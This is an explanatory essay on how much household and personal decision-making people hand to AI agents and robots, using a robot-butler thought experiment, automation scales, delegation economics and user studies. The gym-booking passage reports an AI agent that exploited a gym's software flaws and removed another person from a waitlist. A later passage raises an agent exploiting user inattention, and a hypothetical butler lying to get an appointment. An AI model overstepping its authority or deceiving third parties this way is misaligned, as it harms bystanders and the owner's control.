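# Delegation and dependence: how much of our lives to hand over to intelligent machines

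## The robot butler and the question it raises

Delegation to machines means authorizing a device or program to act on a person's behalf. The practice is old and mostly unremarkable. A thermostat runs the heating, and a standing order at the bank pays the rent. As of late 2026, the range of tasks is much wider. Consumers can hand an artificial intelligence (AI) system their inbox, shopping and investments, and several companies take orders for robots that do housework.

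The robot butler is a thought experiment about handing tasks to a machine one at a time. A household robot starts by keeping track of the food, then takes over more tasks until it runs its owner's finances. Each step looks sensible, but by the end the owner may no longer be able to run her own life.

The story circulates without a known author, but similar ideas have been published. Two law professors, Stucke and Ezrachi (2017), in *How Digital Assistants Can Harm our Economy, Privacy, and Democracy*, warned about the growing power of digital assistants. In a shorter piece, they expected these "digital butlers" to begin with room temperature and music, move on to news and purchases, and become harder to turn off along the way. Earlier, Scott Alexander (2012), in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, imagined an earring whose whispered advice is always better than the wearer's own idea.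 Its advice moves in the opposite direction, from major life decisions down to breakfast and finally to single muscle movements. The wearers become rich and beloved, and after their deaths priests find that their neocortexes have wasted away.

### Seven steps in one house

Gwen Barlow is forty-four, works as a hospital radiographer and lives with her ten-year-old son, Owen. She buys a robot butler because she keeps throwing food away. Over the next six years it takes on the following tasks.

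1. The butler records what food is in the house. On the first evening its list shows eleven eggs, two open jars of the same mustard and a yoghurt that expires on Thursday.
2. It orders the food. In the second month Gwen lets it replace whatever runs low, up to $150 a week.
3. It plans meals and diet. A doctor has told Gwen that her blood pressure is too high, so the butler plans dinners with less salt, and her next reading is better.
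4. It runs the calendar and routine messages. It books the dentist, answers Owen's school and sends birthday wishes to Gwen's sister Carys in a fair imitation of Gwen's style.
5. It pays the bills, including the mortgage, the electricity and the car insurance. In the first month it finds a phone contract that Gwen has been paying for twice.
6. It budgets, saves and invests. Gwen soon has $38,000 put by, more than ever before, though she could not say which funds hold it.
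7. It settles choices about work, home and relationships. A hospital in another city offers Gwen a better post. The butler compares salaries, schools and house prices and advises against the move, and she declines the same evening. The next spring she asks it whether to marry Martin, whom she has been seeing for a year, and acts on the answer.

The usual version stops at step 6. Step 7 extends it to decisions that most people would count among their most personal.

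Nothing in the story malfunctions, and nobody deceives Gwen. Her reasons are ordinary, and the first steps match what people say about real devices. In interviews about smart homes, *Strangers in the Room* (2020) found that people had the fewest reservations about "monitoring activities", in which a device keeps track of things so that they don't have to. They were more hesitant about tasks with consequences in the world, and one imagined finding "loads of rotting food" on the doorstep after a device had ordered badly. That worry applies to step 2, and a butler that orders well removes it.

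### Where is the mistake?

Suppose the seller had offered Gwen everything at once on the first day: a machine that feeds her, writes to her sister, holds her money and tells her whether to marry. Many people would refuse that offer, yet it is hard to say which step she should have refused.

Let A0 stand for the house before the butler, and A1 to A7 for the house after each step. Gwen prefers A1 to A0, A2 to A1, and so on up to A7. If her preferences were transitive (anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z), she would have to prefer A7 to A0. But on the first day she prefers A0 to A7, so her preferences appear to form a loop.

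Philosophers have studied such loops for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. Its best-known example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears an electrical device with 1,001 settings, each sending slightly more current through his body than the last. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he can compare all the settings and then, if he likes, be paid $10,000 to move up by one, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting. Each move looks worth making, but the last setting is excruciating, and he would rather have stayed at zero without the money.

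Gwen's position is similar but less extreme. Her steps are large enough to notice, and no rule stops her from going back. But the earlier steps may have left her unable to go back in practice, and much of the argument about the butler depends on whether they have.

Gwen's preferences also may not form a loop. Perhaps they do, because each step takes away a little practice at cooking or a little knowledge of her own accounts, and these losses matter only when added together. In that case, judging each step more carefully would not help, and she would need to decide in advance where to stop. Alternatively, Gwen may have changed. By the time she consults the butler about Martin, she has had six years to form new habits, and she may never have held all the preferences in the loop at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside people so transformed that no lasting concerns remain,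 since inconsistency over time may then be inevitable. Such people are harder to set aside in the butler story, because the transformation may be exactly what people fear.

Alternatively, the refusal on the first day may be the mistake, a dislike of the unfamiliar that experience would cure. A reader of the earring story took roughly this view, asking why it matters *who* lives such a successful life, as long as someone does. Alexander asked in reply whether the reader would swallow a worm that eats the brain and then lives the same life better. The reply works because the worm is repulsive. Gwen's case is a harder test for both sides because her brain stays intact and her dinners improve.

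The 2026 essay *No Service* predicts that the household robot will move from servant to steward "while the chores stay exactly where they were". In the great houses of Britain, the steward was a servant who kept the accounts, ran the staff and shaped the family's days. Gwen might not notice the change, because she would still see the same machine mopping the same floor.

### Delegation, reliance and dependence

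Everyday speech runs several different relations together under the word "dependence", and the butler's house offers an example of each.

*Delegation* means giving another party the authority to act or decide for you while keeping the power to take it back. Gwen delegates when she sets the $150 limit and lets the butler shop within it. Taking the authority back does not undo what the other party has already done. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal) to a person who has borrowed your credit card: if it buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as one you authorised.

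*Reliance* means acting on the expectation that someone or something else will do its part. Gwen relies on the butler when she drives home without stopping at the supermarket. She relies on her refrigerator in the same sense, though she has not delegated any decision to it.

*Dependence* is reliance that a person could not end without serious loss. If the butler breaks down in the second month, Gwen goes to the shop, but by the sixth year she does not know which bills fall due on Friday or how to reach the accounts that pay them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls this material dependence, which may arise once an assistant handles tasks such as scheduling, social organisation and "the realisation of life goals". The risk it identifies is that users rely deeply on a service that its developers have made no matching commitment to maintain on fair terms.

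*Harmful dependence* is dependence that leaves a person worse off, or less in charge of their life, in a way they could not readily correct. If the butler buys coffee that Gwen dislikes, she is worse off only until she tells it to stop. If it invests her savings badly and she can no longer read the statements, she may not discover that anything needs correcting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 cases of failure between people and AI agents, and places 54 of them under unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency, which it describes as forming through repeated use. These counts don't show how many users become dependent, but they fit the butler story in that a user can become dependent without making a single conspicuous error. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) raises a similar concern about companion robots at home, whose reminders and anticipatory actions may gradually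 make delegation normal. It also describes an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a pet robot.

A person can depend on a machine without being harmed by it. Someone with a pacemaker may be unable to live without it, but the device leaves them better off and takes over none of their decisions. A patient under anaesthetic depends completely on the surgeon, but only for a few hours and for a purpose the patient chose. Whether dependence could be bad in itself, even when it causes no other harm, is a separate question. The same device can also have both good and bad effects. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers associated some robots with greater independence for patients, but worried that relying on them too much could undermine autonomy.

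Harmful dependence can damage both agency and autonomy. *Agency* is the ability to take effective means to one's ends, and *autonomy* is governing one's life by one's own judgement and values. According to *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, ancient Greek writers used the word "autonomy", which originally meant "self-rule", mainly for cities and states, and it was applied to people only much later. In a January 2026 lecture at the University of Oxford, the philosopher Philipp Koralus argued that AI tends to increase agency at the expense of autonomy. People who use it become more effective, he said, and they gain most when they hand over the higher levels of their thinking, such as which alternatives to consider, but at some point the judgement is no longer theirs.

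Gwen's agency rises at step 5, when her bills go out on time and she stops paying twice for a phone. This doesn't reduce her autonomy as long as she would endorse those payments herself. At step 7 she may still get what she aims for, but it is doubtful that the aims are her own. And although the butler gives Gwen more agency than she has ever had, she may be less capable on a day without it than she was when she bought it.

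### How much of the butler exists in late 2026

The body is the less finished part. On 17 September 2026, Figure, a Californian robotics company, published results for robots that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Alexander Levi in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. A partly made bed counted as a failure. A version without the company's pretraining on videos of human activity succeeded in fewer than a tenth of its attempts. This is rapid progress, but a robot that leaves almost half its jobs unfinished is not yet good enough to be a household's butler.

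The robot closest to Gwen's is probably NEO, from the company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and the first American deliveries are due in 2026, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still described it as upcoming in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. At first, NEO will do only basic chores alone, and 1X has blocked it from cooking, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*; for unfamiliar tasks, owners can schedule a session in which a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset steers it. Tau Robotics already sends humanoid cleaners to homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour, but a trained operator controls each one remotely, according to eKriti's *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα*. Cheaper robots are also arriving in quantity.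 In November the Chinese company PrimeBOT finished its 10,000th personal robot, in a range that starts at about $3,000, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Most humanoids do other work, however. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites an estimate that entertainment, research and data collection together accounted for over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026.

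Gwen's butler hardly needs a body, though. Apart from looking into the refrigerator, all seven steps consist of handling information, sending messages and moving money, and software already does much of this. Koetsier reports that 1X staff have connected spare NEO heads, without bodies, to their home systems.

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up within about six weeks, according to KIOS's *AI agents can save you money* (4 December 2026). Muse shops, telephones companies to cancel subscriptions and can connect to a user's bank account to give financial advice. OpenAI's Dots and a rival, Instinct, offer similar help. The columnist Nicole Nguyen tested all three for *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* She had Muse plan a family trip to Switzerland and Dots prepare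 to cancel several subscriptions, leaving the final click to her. She also found that Amazon blocks several outside agents from buying on its site, and that one Muse user woke to find his agent had sent the message "$1" to a dozen people interested in land worth at least $20,000 a plot. Meta attributed similar messages to a display error, which it says it has fixed.

The later steps also exist, in separate products. WTOP's *Now AI Can Use Your Credit Card. Here’s How to Be Careful* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the brokerage Robinhood had agents that make investment trades and card purchases for customers. It also reported that 53% of bank customers had asked an AI for financial advice or information within three months. Asking for advice leaves the decision with the customer, so this figure shows more that people are interested in step 6 than that they have reached it. Step 7 requires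 no access to accounts, and some of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) already described handing general decision-making to chatbots. This suggests that real users don't have to follow the steps in Gwen's order.

Many users do limit what they hand over. KIOS reports that shoppers still prefer to make the final purchase themselves. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, has given Muse access to his inbox and credit card but won't give it access to his bank account. Handing over the inbox was easier because he keeps bank correspondence in a separate one. He reasons that Amazon and countless other companies already have his card, so one more makes little difference, though Gwen could have used the same reasoning at every step.

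## What is handed over at each step

Gwen hands over something different at each step. When the butler lists the eggs, she still decides what to buy. When it invests her savings, it also picks the funds and moves the money. Engineers began describing such differences in the 1970s, for people who steered underwater robots. We can use their scales to describe fairly precisely what Gwen hands over, but not to decide whether she should.

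### Gathering, proposing, choosing and acting

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is meant to help decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In a household, the analysis usually ends in a proposal, so the four become gathering information, proposing options, choosing one and acting on it. For Thursday's dinner, the butler can look in the refrigerator, suggest an omelette or a curry, choose the curry and order the missing coconut milk. Gwen can hand over any of these jobs and keep the others.

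The idea of measuring "how far" is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. People then tended to think that a system was either automated or not, according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, and Sheridan and Verplank countered with ten levels. For a single food order, the levels look like this:

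1. Gwen decides and shops without help.
2. The butler shows her all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It recommends one and orders it if she approves.
6. It orders at six o'clock unless she objects before then.
7. It orders, then tells her.
8. It orders, and tells her only if she asks.
9. It orders, and tells her only if it judges that she should know.
10. It orders whatever it selects and ignores her.

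This short list condenses a three-page table. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that the table covered only "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers extended it to whole systems, and Sheridan remarked that they had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a proper ranking. If a butler narrows Gwen's options to three and she has no other way of learning what it left out, the filtering may matter more than the final pick, even though a butler that picks for her seems to have more power.

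The level also depends on how large the task is, and almost any machine counts as fully automatic if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues mention the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The cars were built to find their own way around a course, but they could not go to a shop and fetch the groceries.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the person's role instead. By "autonomy" they mean how far an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, which has little to do with a person governing her own life. As the agent becomes more independent, the user moves through five roles:

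- An *operator* does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work, and can take over any part of it.
- A *consultant* gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and does the work.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants permission for a consequential action.
- An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

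Consultant and approver are easy to confuse. If Gwen is a consultant, the butler asks what sort of week she expects and what she feels like eating. If she is an approver, it presents a finished menu for her to approve. The word "consultant" can also mislead. In one of the scales compared in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it means an AI that gives advice when a person asks for it, while Feng and colleagues use it for the human when the machine runs the project.

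Their main argument is that independence is a design decision, separate from ability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, and they can let a weak one run unattended if its task is simple. So a more capable butler is not in itself a reason to ask Gwen less often. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale for sorting companies' own agents by risk, with stricter controls for the more independent ones.

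### The seven steps on the scales

The placements below follow Gwen's settings in the story. Another owner could set up the same butler differently.

| Step | Gathers | Proposes | Chooses | Acts | Level (1–10) | Gwen's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Records food | Butler | Gwen | Gwen | Gwen | 1 | Operator |
| 2. Orders food | Butler | Butler | Butler | Butler | 7 | Approver, above $150 |
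| 3. Plans meals and diet | Butler | Butler | Both | Both | 4–5 | Consultant |
| 4. Runs calendar and messages | Butler | Butler | Butler | Butler | 7–8 | Approver, for unusual cases |
| 5. Pays bills | Butler | Butler | Butler | Butler | 7–8 | Approver, for unusual cases |
| 6. Budgets, saves, invests | Butler | Butler | Butler | Butler | 8 | Close to observer |
| 7. Settles work, home, relationships | Butler | Butler | Gwen, formally | Gwen | 4 | Approver |

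Step 1 shows why a single number is not enough. The butler does all the gathering, yet it scores 1 because it takes no part in deciding what to buy.

The levels do not rise with the steps. Ordering milk scores 7, while advising Gwen whether to marry Martin scores only 4, because the butler recommends an answer and she acts on it. The decisions become more important and harder to reverse between step 2 and step 7, but neither scale measures that. Gwen could have kept the butler at level 5 or below and still let it decide whether she married Martin.

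The scales also assume that somebody has noticed a job that needs doing. Johnson and colleagues observe that in Sheridan and Verplank's scheme the human always starts the activity. Robotics researchers are now trying to drop that assumption. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, distinguish three kinds of household help. A reactive robot has a goal and full knowledge of how the person will go about it. A collaborative robot has the goal but must work out the person's habits. An unprompted robot is given no goal and infers from past behaviour what the household will want, such as a coffee at eight with cream and sugar. They argue that only unprompted help fully frees people from the effort of delegating.

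It is also hard to do well. Patel and Chernova tested earlier methods on a simulated resident who adjusted to what the robot did, and they performed far worse than they had on fixed records of behaviour. Some methods created more work than they saved. Patel and Chernova's own method performed much better, so the problem looks solvable, at least in simulation.

Gwen set the goal at step 2, when she told the butler to keep the kitchen stocked. By step 4, the butler may send Carys birthday wishes when Gwen has forgotten the birthday. In that case, she has also handed over the judgement that something was worth doing. This is a fifth thing to hand over, and it comes before the other four.

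### Approving a list unread

Suppose Gwen becomes uneasy about automatic ordering and changes the setting so that the butler needs her approval for every shopping list. This moves it from level 7 to level 5. The lists, each with about forty items, arrive during her hospital shifts. In a year she approves 52 lists between patients without reading any of them.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over it, and the board may approve whatever the executives bring. Gwen has formal authority over her food, but the butler has real authority.

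Aghion and Tirole's model shows why a sensible person might accept this. Let E be the chance that Gwen knows enough to choose well herself, and e the chance that the butler does. Let B be the value to her of the best possible list, and α the share of that value that she gets on average from the list the butler favours. Her expected benefit, before subtracting the effort of keeping informed, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

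She picks the best list and gets B when she is informed, and otherwise accepts the butler's list, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. Suppose the best list is worth $100 to her, the butler is always informed, and α is 0.9. She gets $100 a week if she studies every list and $90 if she studies none. Studying them is therefore worth $10 a week, and if it takes her an hour, she may reasonably decide not to bother.

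The same reasoning applies to the messages, the appointments and the bills. Each approval seems too small to examine closely, but together they cover most of what it takes to run a household. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and Gwen faces a lot of both. They note that an overloaded boss ends up endorsing many projects that are not the best for her.

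In a company, this loss of control has an offsetting benefit. Employees who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects, so a boss who interferes less gets more initiative. That argument is much weaker for a machine, since a butler need not work less carefully when its owner overrules it. Gwen could keep tighter control than most managers without reducing its effort, but she is short of the time and knowledge to do so.

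The distinction also explains the low score of step 7. Only Gwen can accept the job in the other city or marry Martin, so she has full formal authority. But if she asks the butler, has no view of her own, and acts on its answer the same evening, the butler has real authority at level 4. Feng and colleagues treat such rubber-stamping as an open problem for designers. They add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get riskier actions approved. A further problem is that Gwen might not spot a bad list even if she read it.

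### When handing over a decision pays

Economists have also worked out when a person does better by giving away the right to decide. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) traces this literature to Bengt Holmström's 1984 work. The literature's basic rule takes only a few lines to derive.

Let θ (theta) be the right amount for Gwen to spend on food in a given week. It depends on prices, what's left in the cupboard and whether Owen has friends staying. The butler can work out θ and Gwen cannot, but its settings lead it to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. Perhaps the seller earns a commission and has programmed it to favour slightly more expensive brands. Gwen's loss is the square of the gap between actual spending and θ, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

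- If the butler decides, the gap is always b, and the loss is b².
- If Gwen decides, the best she can do is to spend the average amount every week. Her expected loss is then the average squared distance between θ and its mean, which is the variance, σ².

She should therefore delegate when b² is less than σ², or equivalently when |b| < σ.

Suppose the right amount averages $120 a week with a standard deviation, σ, of $20, and the butler overspends by $5 a week. The mean squared error is 25 if Gwen delegates and 400 if she guesses, which is sixteen times as large. She would do better by guessing only if the butler overspent by more than $20 every week.

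She can improve on this with a spending limit. If every amount from about $85 to $155 is equally likely, the best limit is $5 below the top of the range, at about $150, which is the limit she chose. It stops the overspending in the most expensive weeks and lowers her expected loss from 25 to about 23. The gain is small because the bias is small. Limits are more useful when the owner is unsure of the bias. Laussel and Long (2019) found that voters should set both a floor and a cap when they delegate to a politician whose preferences they do not know. The allowed range should widen with uncertainty about the state of the world and narrow with uncertainty about the politician's bias. A buyer who does not know how the seller makes its money should therefore keep the butler on a tighter budget.

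Gwen might prefer to ask the butler what the right amount is and then decide for herself. Wouter Dessein compared asking for advice with handing over the decision in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). If Gwen knows that the butler inflates its figures, she will mark them down. A butler that expects this will inflate them further, and useful information is lost. Dessein found that handing over the decision is better for the owner than asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the owner's uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically leaves the owner worse off than handing over the decision completely, unless the conflict is extreme. Dessein assumes that the adviser shapes its reports to get its way. If the butler reports honestly, Gwen loses only time by asking.

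The rule leaves out a good deal:

- **Mistakes by the butler.** If its estimate of θ has an error variance of τ², delegating costs b² + τ². With a typical error of $10, the total is 125, still well below 400.
- **Finding out.** Gwen could look in the cupboard and check prices herself. If that is cheap, neither guessing nor delegating is her best option.
- **Knowing b.** She needs at least a rough idea of the bias, and a software update could change it overnight.
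- **Change over time.** The rule treats σ as fixed, although her guesses may get worse as her own knowledge fades.
- **Irreversible losses.** A week of overspending is easily absorbed, but a bad investment or an insulting message may not be.
- **The value of deciding.** The formula counts only the result, so it gives no weight to Gwen's wish to choose for herself.

Step 7 has a more basic problem. The formula assumes a correct answer, θ, that the butler knows and Gwen does not, measured on the same scale as the errors. The question of whether to marry Martin may have no such answer.

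### Delegating anything without delegating everything

People usually hand over a loose instruction, such as "sort out the insurance", rather than the kind of well-defined decision discussed so far. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene gives the example of a robot that walks on two legs. The people controlling it don't choose where each foot lands, and nobody minds, because people have deliberately left that decision to the machine. The trouble starts with machines that can act in flexible, open-ended ways. With these, Greene asks, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?"

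He compares it to telling an employee to solve a problem. The boss doesn't add that the employee must not murder anyone, break the law or spend all the company's money on a minor matter, but the instruction depends on loose, unspoken assumptions like these. A person who has grown up among other people already makes most of them, while the owner of a machine has to hope that its training has supplied them.

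In 2026, according to The Indian Express, an Australian man asked his AI agent, which ran on the OpenClaw software and Anthropic's Claude model, to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened, and removed someone ahead of him on the list. He had not told it to get a place by any means necessary. The story rests on the man's own account, but it matches Greene's worry almost exactly.

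The man and the agent had, in effect, the same goal of moving him up the list, so conflicting goals don't explain the case. Measured by his place on the list, the agent's bias b was zero, and he was right to delegate under the economists' rule. But the agent harmed the gym and a stranger, whose interests the rule leaves out. The man could not have authorised the removal even if the agent had asked him, because he had no right to take other people off the list. A person can delegate only the authority they have, but an agent with access to a badly protected system may be able to do far more.

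Gwen's butler could do something similar at step 4 if she told it to get Owen an earlier dentist's appointment. She would want it to phone, ask about cancellations and be polite. A butler that claimed Owen was in severe pain might get the appointment sooner, and she might never find out how.

### Putting the limits in writing

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind try to specify such limits in advance. The paper is mainly about large networks of agents that pass tasks to one another, but much of its framework applies to a single household. The framework is an untested design proposal.

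They propose that an owner describe a task by eleven characteristics before handing it over. Several of these are missing from the scales of automation, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, how much success depends on taste, and whether the effects can be undone. Drafting and sending an email look like one job, but they need different rules because only the drafting can be undone. Gwen might let the butler draft anything to Carys but send only routine messages.

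The description of the task then determines how much freedom the agent has. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish narrow tasks, which have a strict specification, from open-ended ones, in which the agent sets its own intermediate goals. "Get me into the class" is open-ended, while "Look every morning at six, and book a place if one is free" is narrow and leaves much less room for surprises. The narrow version may work less well, because any restriction that rules out a bad method may also rule out a good one that the owner hadn't thought of.

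Their rule for dividing up work, "contract-first decomposition", is that an owner should delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. A task that is too vague or takes too much effort to check should be split until each part can be checked. "Look after my money" fails this test. "Pay the electricity bill by Friday if it is under $200" passes, since Gwen can confirm it from one line of her bank statement.

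The proposal ties permissions to the stakes. An agent can have standing permission for routine work that is easily reversed. For high-stakes work, it would get access only when needed and for as long as the task lasts, in some cases after a person has approved it. Permissions should also name the allowed operations, so an agent might be able to read certain records but not change them. If it passes part of a job to another agent, it should pass on only the access that part requires. If its behaviour looks abnormal, its access should end automatically.

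In the gym case, these rules would let the agent view the timetable and change its owner's bookings but nobody else's. The rules alone would not have been enough, because the agent got in through faults in the gym's software, which a customer's settings cannot repair. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to stop and ask about a request that passes their safety rules but is ambiguous in context. That would have helped here if the agent had recognised the ambiguity.

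Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify the highest level of independence at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover a particular set of tools and would need renewing when the tools changed. If household butlers had such certificates, connecting a butler to a bank account at step 5 would trigger a new review, whereas in the story Gwen only changes a setting.

As Aghion and Tirole's model makes clear, each extra request for approval takes up Gwen's attention, and if there are too many she will go back to approving them unread. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the effort of checking long chains of machine reasoning makes it harder for people to catch errors. A spending cap or an expiry date avoids this problem because it works even when she is not paying attention. A sensible arrangement would use such automatic limits for most things and save her approval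 for the few decisions she will read about.

Step 7 is the hardest to fit into the framework. Gwen can verify the butler's figures on pay, schools and housing in the other city, but splitting the question further won't let her verify that the move is right for her, because that depends on how much she cares about each. For highly subjective tasks, Tomašev and colleagues typically require a human to specify the values. Under their rules, the butler could prepare almost all of the decision, but Gwen would have to say what matters to her before it recommended anything.

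## How people decide what to delegate, and why the next step follows

Google DeepMind's rules describe how a careful owner would delegate. Most people have no such rules and decide task by task. Surveys, usage records and experiments show roughly where they stop delegating and give some clues about why they later delegate more.

### Where people say they stop

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had already used AI. Between April and July 2026, each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

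Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication (2.37), learning (2.26), household management (2.09), personal finance (2.07), work (1.96), physical health (1.95), creative work (1.93) and mental health (1.51). In 15% of all answers people wanted the AI to do everything, and in 16% they wanted it to do nothing.

This order differs from that of Gwen's steps. Messages and appointments, which she hands over at step 4, scored higher than running the house, and money scored about the same as the house. Opinions on money were more divided than the average suggests, with 17% of answers favouring handing over everything and 19% nothing. The finance tasks were also fairly mild, covering budgets, subscriptions, credit scores and account summaries but not choosing investments. The household tasks were recipes, heating and lighting, repairs, safety monitoring and entertainment, so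 nobody rated letting a machine buy the food. On average, fewer than 60 people rated each task, too few to compare single tasks reliably.

Trust was the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. When people trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale, they wanted to hand over 0.47 points more, with the other factors held constant. They also wanted more automation if they were happy for the AI to take the lead (0.20 per point), had used AI for the same task before (0.16) or expected to save money (0.07 per point). They wanted less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling (0.08 per point). These are correlations, so people may want automation because they trust the machine, or they may say they trust it because they already like the idea.

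People worried most about privacy in finance and mental health, but privacy concern did not clearly predict their answers once Wheeler and colleagues had accounted for the other factors. Neither did a task's importance for a person's long-term well-being or identity. However, the analysis compares tasks within the same area of life, so it can't rule out that people are reluctant to delegate mental health tasks in general because mental health matters so much to who they are.

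Wheeler and colleagues then asked everyone who wanted at least some AI involvement how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% described help or collaboration, 48% described the AI carrying out the task, and 26% included both. One person wanted the AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy", meaning that the machine does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or a power to override, so the evidence that people want the final say is weaker than the label suggests. The others may have assumed they would have it, or may not have minded going without it.

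### What users of one agent handed over

People risk nothing when they answer a survey, so it helps to look at what they do. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an agent that can click, type, send and buy. Five of its six authors work at Perplexity, which let them use its internal data. The paper classified requests made by 100,000 users between 9 July and 22 October 2025, counting only those in which the agent controlled the browser or acted in another application. About 55% of these were personal.

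| Subject of the request | Looking | Committing |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | 93% searched | 9.5% booked |
| Lodging | 93% searched | 5.5% booked |
| Restaurants | 74% searched | 25% booked |
| Email | 49% searched | 9.6% sent |
| Investments and banking | 75% summarised investment information | 7.8% bought or sold shares |

Of the requests about goods, 72% included a product search and 20% added something to the cart, but fewer than 5% included the purchase. Most users had the agent gather information and propose options, but kept the choice and the purchase for themselves. Comet did not require this. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of AI agents, Comet continues without asking once it has started, while ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations.

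The table probably exaggerates this caution. Anyone booking a holiday looks at many flights and buys one, so searches would outnumber bookings even if the agent made every booking. Early Comet users were also more technically minded than most people, and weeks after the study ended, Perplexity released a new version of the agent that performed 23% better. *How are AI agents used* (2026) notes that the wider evidence is limited too, since existing studies focus on American platforms and reveal little about which actions agents can take.

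### The price of deciding for oneself

The economists' rule for delegating gave no weight to Gwen's wish to choose for herself. Experiments suggest that this wish has a measurable price.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants, mostly students, bet on quiz questions. They first estimated how likely they were to answer each of their own questions correctly, and how likely a partner was to answer each of his. They then made ten choices between a bet that paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly and one that paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly. Based on their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.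 The working version of the paper (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) put the average premium at between $0.62 and $1.19 per bet. The most common premium was zero, and some people preferred not to have control, so the average comes from a minority who strongly preferred to have it.

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) came closer to the butler by using algorithms as advisers. The study's 50 participants picked one of two shapes. In half the trials, the right shape won £10, and in the other half, the wrong shape lost £10. The outcomes were random, so people picked the right shape only half the time. Before each pick, they could hand the choice to an algorithm whose success rate and fee were shown on the screen.

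Delegating would have paid in half of the trials, but participants delegated in only about 29%. They kept the choice 47% to 48% of the time when delegating would have paid, and delegated 5% of the time when it would not have. They became indifferent between the two options only when the algorithm's pick was worth £3.15 more than their own, or £4.18 more when they stood to lose money. Overconfidence explains part of this, since they believed they were right 57% of the time. After accounting for that belief, the differences are still £2.50 and £3.53. Participants also estimated quite accurately how well they had delegated, so they seem to have known that keeping control was costing them money.

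Studying the weekly shopping list raised its value to Gwen from $90 to $100. If she also placed the 8% to 15% premium on making the choice herself, applied to the $90, studying the list would be worth about $17 to $24 to her instead of $10, which might justify an hour of her time. This is only a rough comparison, because picking a shape takes seconds, while reading forty items between patients is work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect people to value choosing less when the choice is unpleasant, and say that delegating may then have a value of its own. If so, people will keep the choices they enjoy and delegate the tedious ones, such as comparing car insurance.

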